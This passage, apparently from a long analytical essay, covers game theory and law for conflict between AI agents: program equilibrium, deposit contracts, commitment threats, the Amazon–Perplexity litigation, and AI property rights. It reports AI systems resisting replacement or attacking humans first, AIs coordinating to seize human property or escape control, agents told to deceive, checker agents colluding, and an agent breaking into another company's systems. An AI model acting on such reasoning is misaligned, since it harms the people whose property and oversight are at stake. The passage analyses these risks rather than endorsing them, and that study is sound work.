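Proof-based programs can also arm unexpectedly. Suppose two programs each hold 20 unless they can prove that their rival will hold 50. If X is "both programs hold 50", the same argument shows that they will find a proof of X and arm fully, even though their rule sounds more peaceful than the one above.

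Proofs about large neural networks may be impossible in practice, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs simulate each other instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, which takes 19 simulations on average if ε is 0.05. A cheat can exploit the unconditional cooperation, but in the arms example it gains from cheating only if ε is above about two thirds.

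With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step and may never stop growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared sequence, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

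### Language models as readers

For a long time, reading an opponent's code was too hard to be useful. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

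That would be accurate enough for the arms agreement. Suppose an honest program judges its rival correctly with probability a, and holds 20 if it predicts that the rival will keep to the limit and 50 if not. When two honest programs meet, each has an expected payoff of 50 + 30a, which is about 76 when a is 0.88. A program that always holds 50 has an expected payoff of about 55 against an honest one. The honest program does better as long as a is above roughly 60%. But this assumes that a cheat is as easy to judge as an honest program. The strategies in the test came from a public library, and their programmers had no reason to disguise them.

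Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. The agents could rewrite their programs ten times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types.

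The researchers also simulated competition in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own score displaced all the others. The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later, when they mostly reacted to the results of earlier rounds. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first appears.

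Glass used plain English instead of code. Nine strategies, each written as a short document, took turns deciding whether to share a sum equally or keep all of it. In each pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the decider's rule. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, the one that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. Sharing required little sacrifice in this game, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. The same neutral model read every document, whereas real rivals would each use their own reader and might disagree about what a text commits its owner to.

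Agents may not need to read each other's code if they trust a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where individual and collective interests conflict. When a game was played once with no means of commitment, all six models always defected. Contracts that attach payments to actions and mediators that decide for players who delegate to them worked best. A mediator for the arms agreement would set each agent's arms at 20 if both delegated to it, and a delegating agent's arms at 50 if only that agent did. An agent would then gain nothing by refusing to join, as in program equilibrium.

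### Deposits that a contract can seize

Suppose each agent puts a deposit into a smart contract that neither can alter, and loses it if it exceeds the agreed limit. With a limit of G each, the best breach gains the cheat 2(√50 − √G)², and if the contract learns of a breach with probability q, the deposit has to be at least

2(√50 − √G)² / q.

| Arms limit (G) | Each consumes | Deposit needed if the contract learns of every breach | ...of half | ...of one in ten |
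|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 13.5 | 27 | 135 |
| 8 | 92 | 36 | 72 | 360 |
| 2 | 98 | 64 | 128 | 640 |

Stricter limits on arming leave more to consume but require larger deposits. If each agent can deposit at most 50 and the contract detects half of all breaches, the strictest enforceable limit is 12.5.

A deposit works even against disposable accounts because the contract collects the money in advance. A later penalty cannot deter them, because someone would have to find the account's owner to collect it. But the agents can't use the money while the contract holds it, and a flaw in the contract would expose both deposits to thieves.

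A contract written in code can hold only what its own system controls, such as cryptocurrency or other digital tokens. It could hold prepaid computing credit only if the provider agreed to follow its instructions. It cannot hold a chip or take back knowledge of a rival's weaknesses.

A contract written in code can act only on the data it receives. It can check that a payment has arrived, that a message carries a valid signature or that a file matches a fingerprint recorded earlier. It cannot detect what a processor in a private building is doing, and unlike a court, it cannot order a search or question witnesses, so someone has to report breaches to it. A cheat with a deposit of 27 would pay almost that much for a false report that it had complied, so the reporter needs to have more than 27 to lose. Giving the victim the forfeited deposit would compensate it for the breach, but it would also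 give each side a reason to accuse the other falsely.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents agree to binding payments that depend on what happens in a game. They prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium leads to the best collective outcome, but their proof covers only games in which the players can observe everything.

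### The arms that nobody declares

Program equilibrium assumes that the program controls everything its side does, so it doesn't stop an owner from cheating by other means. An agent could submit a program that holds 20 and have another copy of itself, on another machine, spend 23 more units on attacks. It would get 93.5, the same as if it had cheated openly against a trusting rival.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn only part of the truth about each other. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. If the programs can't detect deviations, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which in the arms example means 50 each. The paper also warns that agents meant to check each other's work could use transparency to collude against the people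 relying on those checks.

Even an honest declaration is hard to interpret, because compute and skill at finding flaws can be used for peaceful purposes as well as for attack. An inspector who sees 40 units spent on "security testing" has to work out how much of that spending is arming.

Research on international AI agreements, which would face the same problem between states, suggests how far inspection can go. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into watching known facilities, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden compute. They argue that the first two remain technically possible even when small amounts of compute are enough for a violation. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building as a last resort, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Finding hidden compute fails first. Satellites reliably detect data centres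 that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. These figures cover only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden data centres or computing work spread over many small sites. In the arms example, the breach is 23 hours of processing time, which an agent could run on one rented machine.

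Inspection can also weaken the side that submits to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control fails mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance but not enough to threaten security. Reading a rival's code to check its arms can also reveal flaws in the code. If only one of the two agents is inspected, and what the other learns makes its own 20 units of arms count double, the inspected agent's share falls to a third of 160, or about 53. That is only about 3 more than it would get under anarchy. If the other agent's arms counted more than 2.2 times, the inspected agent would do better to refuse the agreement. Under the ratio form, the effects cancel out when both sides learn the same amount.

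According to the same source, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that the conflict between verification and secrecy is worst for technologies that are widely used in the civilian economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Compute meets both conditions. Earlier treaties offer little help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to judge how someone uses software, and can work without seeing much of the valuable research behind a weapon.

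Shulman suggested that agents could inspect in joint teams of trusted copies, an option human inspectors lack. Such an inspector could read everything, report only "complies" or "does not comply", and then be deleted. This would keep secrets safe, but the inspector could still examine only the machines it was shown.

### Threats written in code

Code that makes promises reliable can also make threats reliable. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out that a smart contract can commit its owner to act against the owner's interest in certain situations, so that others believe a threat they would otherwise dismiss. In their example, one player's contract ruins both players unless the other accepts a loss of 1, which gives the first player a gain of 1.

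In the basic model, a contract of this kind can be very profitable. Suppose agent 1 deploys a contract that puts all 100 of its units into arms unless agent 2 holds no more than a tenth of a unit of arms, in which case it puts in only 1. Agent 2 gets about 18 if it gives in and at most 17 if it resists, so it gives in, and agent 1 ends up with about 181. Judged only by the level of arms, this would be the most successful agreement in the section, since nobody fights and arming almost disappears. But it is predation, because it leaves agent 2 much poorer than under anarchy.

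Agent 2 could try to protect itself with its own contract that rules out giving in, but this works only if agent 2 deploys first. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, the first contract can depend on the second one's terms, so agent 1's contract can punish agent 2 for binding itself. They also note that deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always choose an empty contract. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives a market example in which the first vendor to commit sells at full price and takes everything the buyer would have gained.

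If being first is so valuable, agents will race to commit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an arms race in commitments between AI assistants. It compares the winner to a driver who is heading straight for another car and throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. If both drivers do this at the same time, they crash. Similarly, two agents whose contracts both demand surrender would each put 100 into arms and produce nothing.

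Suppose each agent decides whether to deploy such a contract without knowing the other's choice, and both arm with 50 if neither deploys one. Each agent would like to be the only one to commit. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits with probability 0.88, so both commit 77% of the time, and each expects only 22, less than half of what it gets under ordinary anarchy. There are also equilibria in which one agent always commits and the other always gives in, but they require both agents to know in advance which one will commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this sort of reason, since it also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

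Some contract designs keep more of the benefit than of the harm. A contract that takes effect only when both sides sign it can enforce the limit of 20 but cannot threaten anyone who hasn't signed. However, it would be difficult to stop agents from also deploying one-sided contracts. An agent could protect itself from threats by being visibly unable to read its rival's contracts, since a threat has no effect on an agent that cannot learn of it. But it would then be unable to join a program equilibrium.

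Principals could also reduce the damage when threats collide. Levine describes work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on changing what agents can do and what they are rewarded for, so that no principal is worse off however the agents play. For example, two principals might have their agents carry out threats only in a simulation but treat simulated losses as real. The agents would threaten and give in as before, but a collision would leave the goods intact. This approach also depends on verification, since each principal would need to be sure that the other's agent had been changed.

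### Disclosure on conditions

Code can also remove one of the causes of war that Fearon identified, private information that a side can't safely reveal. In the earlier example, each side loses 1 by fighting, and A demands 61 out of 100 without knowing how strong B is. If B is the stronger side, it fights, and on average A gets 39 and B gets 59. B can't safely prove its strength if that strength comes from a flaw in A's system, because A could then repair the flaw.

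In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton added conditional disclosure to games between programs that can read each other. A program reveals private information only if the other program is bound to respond in an agreed way. B's program could show the flaw only to a program that will then demand 40 and won't pass on what it saw. A would get 40 instead of 39, and B 60 instead of 59. If B is weak, its program shows nothing, A demands 61 and B accepts. This ends the fights, which used to happen half the time.

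The programs still have to be open to each other, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says may be impractical. Conditional disclosure also suits bargaining better than arms control. B can prove that it has found a flaw by showing it, but to prove that it is keeping to an arms limit, B would have to show that it has found no others and that none of its copies is looking for more on an undeclared machine.

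## Does human law already take agents out of anarchy?

Most of today's agents do not operate under anarchy. They run on machines that somebody owns, for principals whom courts can order to pay or prosecutors can charge. How much this matters depends on how much of an agent's output the law protects.

### What partial protection saves

With a secure share of σ, the agents contest only the rest of their output, so agent 1's payoff becomes

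V1 = σ × (R − G1) + (1 − σ) × p1 × (2R − G1 − G2).

Take m = 1 and equal arms G. One more unit of arms raises an agent's share of the contested pot by 1/(4G). It also costs the agent σ of protected output and half of the contested output it would have made:

(1 − σ) × 2(R − G)/(4G) = σ + (1 − σ)/2.

This rearranges to

G = (1 − σ)R/2, with (1 + σ)R/2 left for each agent to consume.

| Secure share (σ) | Arms per agent, m = 1 | Each consumes, m = 1 | Arms per agent, m = 2 |
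|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With R = 100, protecting 80% of output cuts each agent's arming from 50 to 10. Each agent then consumes 40 more than under anarchy, so it could pay the authority 30 in tax and still be better off by 10.

Protection also makes skill an advantage again. In the earlier example, an agent four times as productive as its rival ended up with 83 goods, while the rival got 167. If the law protects 80% of output, the skilled agent gets about 325 and the rival about 139.

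### What enforcement needs

The law protects property after a theft only if the victim can identify the responsible party, that party can pay, and a court has jurisdiction over that party. The evidence must also persuade the court, and the court must act before the loss becomes permanent.

If each of the five conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 77% chance that a court returns an agent's stolen goods. For a risk-neutral agent, this is equivalent to a σ of 0.77, and each agent then arms with about 11. If each condition holds 80% of the time, σ is only 0.33 and arming rises to 34. If four conditions hold 95% of the time and the fifth only 10%, σ is 0.08 and each agent arms with 46, nearly as much as it would without law. In practice, the conditions tend to fail together, since a raider abroad is often both hard to identify and hard to sue, so σ is higher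 than multiplying the probabilities suggests.

Courts also protect some prizes better than others. A thief can pay back money, but nobody can make a copied file secret again.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In the longest-running American test of who is responsible for an agent's actions, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose agent can log into customers' accounts and place orders. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity chose not to send the label, called a user-agent string, that would have identified the agent to Amazon and let Amazon block it.

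On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. According to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*, she relied on a 2016 ruling that a platform can shut out another company even if users willingly gave that company their passwords. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

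The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before it, the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They left open whether Perplexity was liable on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs).

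The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon turned from hacking law to contract law. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

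More than a year after Amazon sued, the dispute was still unresolved. Meanwhile, on 20 September, Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without a court order, after Meta declined a request to stop Muse from shopping there. Blocking is a form of private defence, which should increase under the secure-share formula when legal protection weakens. After the August ruling, Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) advised retailers to improve their bot detection and tighten their terms of use, but lawyers' advice does not show how much retailers spent.

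Perplexity and Amazon also disagree about what belongs to whom. Perplexity says users may choose their own AI, and that Amazon wants to keep out agents that cannot see its advertising. Amazon says a shop may decide which intermediaries it deals with. The law has to settle which of them holds the right before it can protect anyone's share.

Holding users responsible may give a platform little protection. If a million users each cost Amazon $5, the total loss is $5 million, but suing any one of them would cost far more than Amazon could recover. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users and whether Amazon could pursue them instead. If the court's approach spreads, agent developers will have a reason to route every action through the user's device.

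The ruling is also hard to apply to an agent that attacks on its own initiative. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. A company in that position may still be liable for negligence, but prosecutors might struggle to prove a hacking charge.

### Regulators

Public agencies can act for victims who are too scattered to sue. On 30 September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency had opened the investigation during the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and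 could end in civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

The FTC has since subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, alleging violations of consumer protection law.

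A subpoena improves the evidence because it can force the company to produce records that it might not choose to share with a victim. But consumer protection law secures property only indirectly. The breach of its systems harmed Hugging Face as a rival business, not as OpenAI's customer, and a civil penalty would go to the government instead of the victim.

### Identifying agents

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what legal infrastructure would give AI agents reasons to behave well. They compare an agent's training goals to an incomplete contract, because a developer cannot fully specify what it wants from an agent, just as an employer cannot write down everything it wants from an employee. The developer therefore cannot be sure what the agent is trying to achieve. In experiments, some language models have made choices like textbook economic agents, but other researchers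 dispute that the models' preferences are stable, so it is uncertain how well they would respond to fines.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that shows why identification matters. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot perfectly tell sound machines from "mutant" ones that are prone to copy themselves, the mutants spread until machines produce only other machines and human consumption falls to zero.

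One remedy is to give each agent an identifier that links it to a responsible person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this link thin identity and compare it to banks' checks on their customers. They expect people to resist it, because even a careful owner is safer from lawsuits if nobody can trace its agents. The user-agent string in the Perplexity case illustrates a commercial reason to resist. A label that helps victims trace an agent also helps platforms exclude it, so the agent's developer may prefer to leave the label off.

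### Which copies should pay?

Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing every agent to a person would not be enough. If a supermarket employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the supermarket, because the employee could most easily have prevented the attack. Similarly, a principal may be unable to foresee what an agent will do, even after choosing and supervising it carefully. To deter the agent itself, the law has to penalize whatever shares the goal behind the attack. They call this thick identity.

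Suppose ten copies of an agent work towards one shared goal and each holds 10 units of compute. One copy raids a rival and gains 30 for the group. If a court can seize only that copy's 10, the raid is profitable even when the court always catches the raider. If the court can seize the group's 100, raiding stops being profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 30%. But if the ten copies pursue unrelated goals, seizing all 100 punishes nine innocent agents and deters the raider no more than seizing its own 10 would.

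Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run, so that the law would not have to count copies directly. An A-corp could own compute, sign contracts and be sued. Every legally recognised action would need the A-corp's digital certificate, and the managing agent could lend limited powers to other agents. The managers would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others might waste or steal the company's resources. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Each surviving company should therefore behave roughly like one agent, with property that a court can seize.

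The proposal leaves a gap in preventing appropriation, which matters most in conflict models. A certificate controls contracts and payments because the other party can refuse to deal without one, but an agent can break into a server without a certificate. A-corps could also hold few assets on purpose, as some human companies do, which would make them as hard to punish as disposable accounts. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law would have to require A-corps, and suggest enforcing the rules where agents need access to US markets or compute.

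Other legal scholars prefer to keep responsibility with people. Arbel and colleagues cite Lynn LoPucki, who argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly serve criminals. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who think that technical and commercial systems already constrain agents considerably and that the companies deploying agents should be responsible for the harm they cause.

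### Would legal rights keep the peace between people and AI?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply game theory to future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would prefer to replace it with one that shares 80%. A system that expects to be replaced has reason to resist, and if it did, governments would help the developer shut it down. Each side therefore does best by permanently disabling the other first.

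Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. The numbers below illustrate their argument, with the human payoff first.

| | AIs hold back | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

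Salib and Goldstein reject two obvious legal remedies. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little deterrence if they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be shut down mostly transfers value from people to AIs. In the illustration, AIs hold back only if peace gives them at least 4, which leaves humans with 2, so humans attack. People also could not credibly promise to keep honouring the right as the systems grew more capable.

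Their own proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They imagine billions of small deals, such as compute in exchange for medical research, rather than a single contract banning war, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Unlike a right against shutdown, trade increases the total value to be shared.

If trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from peace, holding back against a peaceful opponent is worth 8 and attacking one is worth only 4. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because holding back against an attacker still brings 0 instead of 1. A side does better by holding back if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below 80%, or below 50% if trade adds only 2. Legal rights therefore make it worthwhile to trust the other side, but they don't guarantee that either side will.

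The gains from trade also have to last. Suppose trade brings each side 1 in every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) now. This must exceed 1 to outweigh the temptation to attack, so δ must be above 0.5. An AI system that expects to be replaced next week and does not care about its successor would gain almost nothing from future trade.

A growing gap in power could undo the result as well. If AIs became strong enough to gain 10 from a one-sided attack, they would gain more by attacking than by keeping a peace worth 8. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to systems of moderate power and say that private rights are "not a panacea". Property could also widen the gap, because an AI system that earns compute can use it for arms.

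Another objection is that people may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of software or 10 units of care in an hour, while a person can produce 1 of either. To produce a unit of care, the AI gives up 10 units of software and the person gives up 1, so both gain if the AI buys care for 5 units of software. Trade can therefore continue, but people are not guaranteed a living wage. If the AI could use people's land and electricity more profitably than they do, it might gain more by seizing these resources than by trading.

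The model also treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this is plausible for copies that share goals and coordinate, but leave open how to count AI systems in general. If there are many separate contestants, a contract with one does not restrain the others.

### Where law reaches least

Law that restrains most agents may do little to protect an owner, because an unrestrained raider on the internet can reach any connected owner, while a burglar can rob only a limited number of houses in a night. If the law stops 99 of 100 raiders and the last has enough compute, the owner in the fortification model must still spend the full kV to deter it.

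Stolen and openly published models are one gap in human law. Anyone with suitable chips can run a copy, and the developer may not know it exists. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home network whose agents connect to a defence contractor's systems without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents have stopped running, and nobody admits to operating the one that approved the connection. If an agent runs on a hijacked machine, the machine's owner is also a victim.

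Governments can also shelter raiders or employ them. A foreign court may order a company to pay, but it can do little to enforce the order if the company has no money or customers in the court's country. Controls on chips, cloud services and market access can constrain some of these companies without their own government's help, but they do little against a state that already has its own data centres.

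An agent may also outlast its principal. Suppose someone dies leaving an agent with $1,200 in cryptocurrency and a server that costs $100 a month. If its payments continue automatically, the agent can run for another year, or indefinitely if it earns at least $100 a month. Heirs who know about it can take over the account or shut it down. If nobody knows about it and it attacks someone, the victim's best remaining recourse is the hosting company, which can switch off the server once someone traces the attack to it.

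## Would agents respect property if no human court could reach them?

An agent might run on machines that no government controls, or be strong enough to ignore a court's judgment. It could still leave other people's property alone if it had its own reasons to.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not win a war against them. He thinks fondness for Alaskans is part of the reason, but that the main reason is fear of the precedent. If the majority took one group's property, everyone else would wonder whether they were next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

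On this view, property is a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps because it expects the others to. The argument does not require AIs to like people or trade with them. Salib and Goldstein's case for legal rights assumes that AIs would want to buy human labour, but in Assadi's account people could produce nothing and live off their investments.

Suppose an AI owns W and would gain g by joining in the seizure of human property. Joining raises the chance that others will later take everything the AI owns by q. The AI gives that later loss a weight of D, which is lower the further off the loss is. Seizure does not pay if

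qD × (W + g) > g.

If the AI owns 100 and would gain 5, qD has to be only about 5% to deter it from seizing property. If it owns 100 and would gain 100, qD has to be above 50%, and if it owns 1 and would gain 100, above 99%. If other Americans divided Alaska's trillion dollars equally, each would get about $3,000, which is little to risk a house for. AIs start with little to lose and much to gain, since people own nearly everything. Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and hold property so that they have something to lose. The danger would be greatest if AIs grew strong enough to seize property before they had accumulated much of their own.

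Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to nationalise industry, requisition crops and end private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. A civil war was under way, so confiscation did not cause the whole collapse. The comparison with AIs is also limited because the Bolsheviks took from people who were working. Filan objects that property rights are useful because they encourage productive parties to work and invest, so AIs would lose little by taking from people who produce nothing.

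Assadi replies that AIs will become obsolete too. He imagines A, B and C models, each more capable than the last. The A models still do useful work, but one day they won't, and then they will be idle owners, as people are. If they have helped establish a rule that idle owners may lose everything, it will apply to them too.

The pace of progress therefore affects whether an AI would seize property. An AI with a yearly δ of 0.9 that expects to be obsolete in five years gives the later loss a weight of 0.59. If it expects to be obsolete in 30 years, the weight is 0.04, and it would seize even the 5 in the example, although it was certain to be ruined later. An AI that can keep upgrading itself does not face this loss.

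For AIs that will never be obsolete, Assadi suggests a different restraint, the risk that weaker AIs will strike. Suppose the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and pay weaker ones 40 a year to do the rest. If seizing human property would yield 5 a year but lead the weaker AIs to demand 20% more pay, the strongest would lose 8 a year in extra wages, more than they gained.

Filan points out that the strongest AIs could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi agrees but says that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs that expected to lose theirs could destroy them first. He adds that small, cheap models may always be best for simple repetitive work, in which case the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they had removed.

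### Could AIs keep property rights to themselves?

A precedent frightens other owners only if they think they could be treated as the victim was. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AIs would think this when the victim is human. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise strictly respect one another's property while taking everything that people own. In that case, q in the inequality above would be close to zero.

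Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of trusting each other that people cannot use. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that represents them both. People could not join in because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They can't say when or how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that it would not last.

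Assadi thinks the comparison with animals is misleading, because people fail to trade with animals mainly because they can't communicate with them. Borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, he says people would hire ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand an offer of wages. Filan replies that AIs may have concepts that people cannot understand, just as ants cannot understand a contract. Assadi answers that parties can share simple rules even if they don't share complicated ones. For example, Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he does not understand its corporate structure.

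Police and courts protect the ice-cream seller, so his example is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that property can be secure despite a large gap in sophistication when someone enforces property rights, but not how Amazon would behave without enforcement.

Filan's harder case is that people know stronger minds than theirs may arrive, yet fear of setting a bad example hasn't stopped them from eating pigs. Assadi replies that most people have never considered the possibility, while AIs will know for certain that others will succeed them. He adds that animals don't observe a rule against killing, so people who kill them aren't breaking a shared rule. This second answer depends on how people behave, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about what would happen if humans were carrying out widespread attacks on AIs.

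A seizure also needs enough participants. Suppose it succeeds only if ten AIs all join, and each would gain 10 from success and lose 20 from a failed attempt. If each AI independently kept its word 80% of the time, all ten would join only 11% of the time, and the attempt would be a bad bet. If mind-reading or agreements in code raised each AI's reliability to 99%, all ten would join 90% of the time, and the attempt would be worth about 7 to each. Ten copies of one model might decide alike, so the number of separate decisions could be much smaller than the number of agents.

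Assadi doubts that reliability will rise that far. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that a party to a jointly built AI could hide a back door in it. He accepts that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to keep property rights, because property rights exist to solve those problems.

He names two further exceptions. If a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encountered human society, he expects it would be more likely to expropriate people. He cites Tasmania, where European settlers met a population that had been isolated for about 12,000 years. The two groups shared no legal system, and he says there were no authorities to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony. Elsewhere conquerors took less. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British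 rule until 1948.

The remaining exception is a single AI that outgrows everyone else, since it would have no peers to draw lessons from its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome plausible but hard to call. Assadi puts the chance of an explosion in software capability, the usual route to it, at 5–10%. His estimate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has been above 1 in AI, based on data he calls extremely noisy, but he lowers his estimate because chips and outside data would be fixed during an explosion. If he is wrong to lower it, a single AI outgrowing everyone else is about as likely as not.

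### Taking less now to take more later

Even an AI without rivals might leave people something. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only resources, such as zinc for making paperclips. It trades with people as long as they can punish theft and would lose less by doing so than from the theft itself. The paper then removes people's protections one at a time.

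Suppose the ASI is too strong to punish, but people can move their production to the territory of a rival ASI. In each period it can steal everything and get S, or skim and get T. After a theft people leave for good, and it gets only s in every later period. Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) and skimming T/(1 − δ), so it skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, δ has to be at least 0.67. Thompson then supposes that people cannot leave. Those who have lost everything still have little reason to keep producing, so income falls to s after a theft, as before, and the condition is the same. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's stake in its subjects' output an "encompassing interest". Thompson expects an ASI to have one, and to be patient enough to act on it, because a program has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which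 some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one take more.

Everything here depends on s, the income that remains after the theft.

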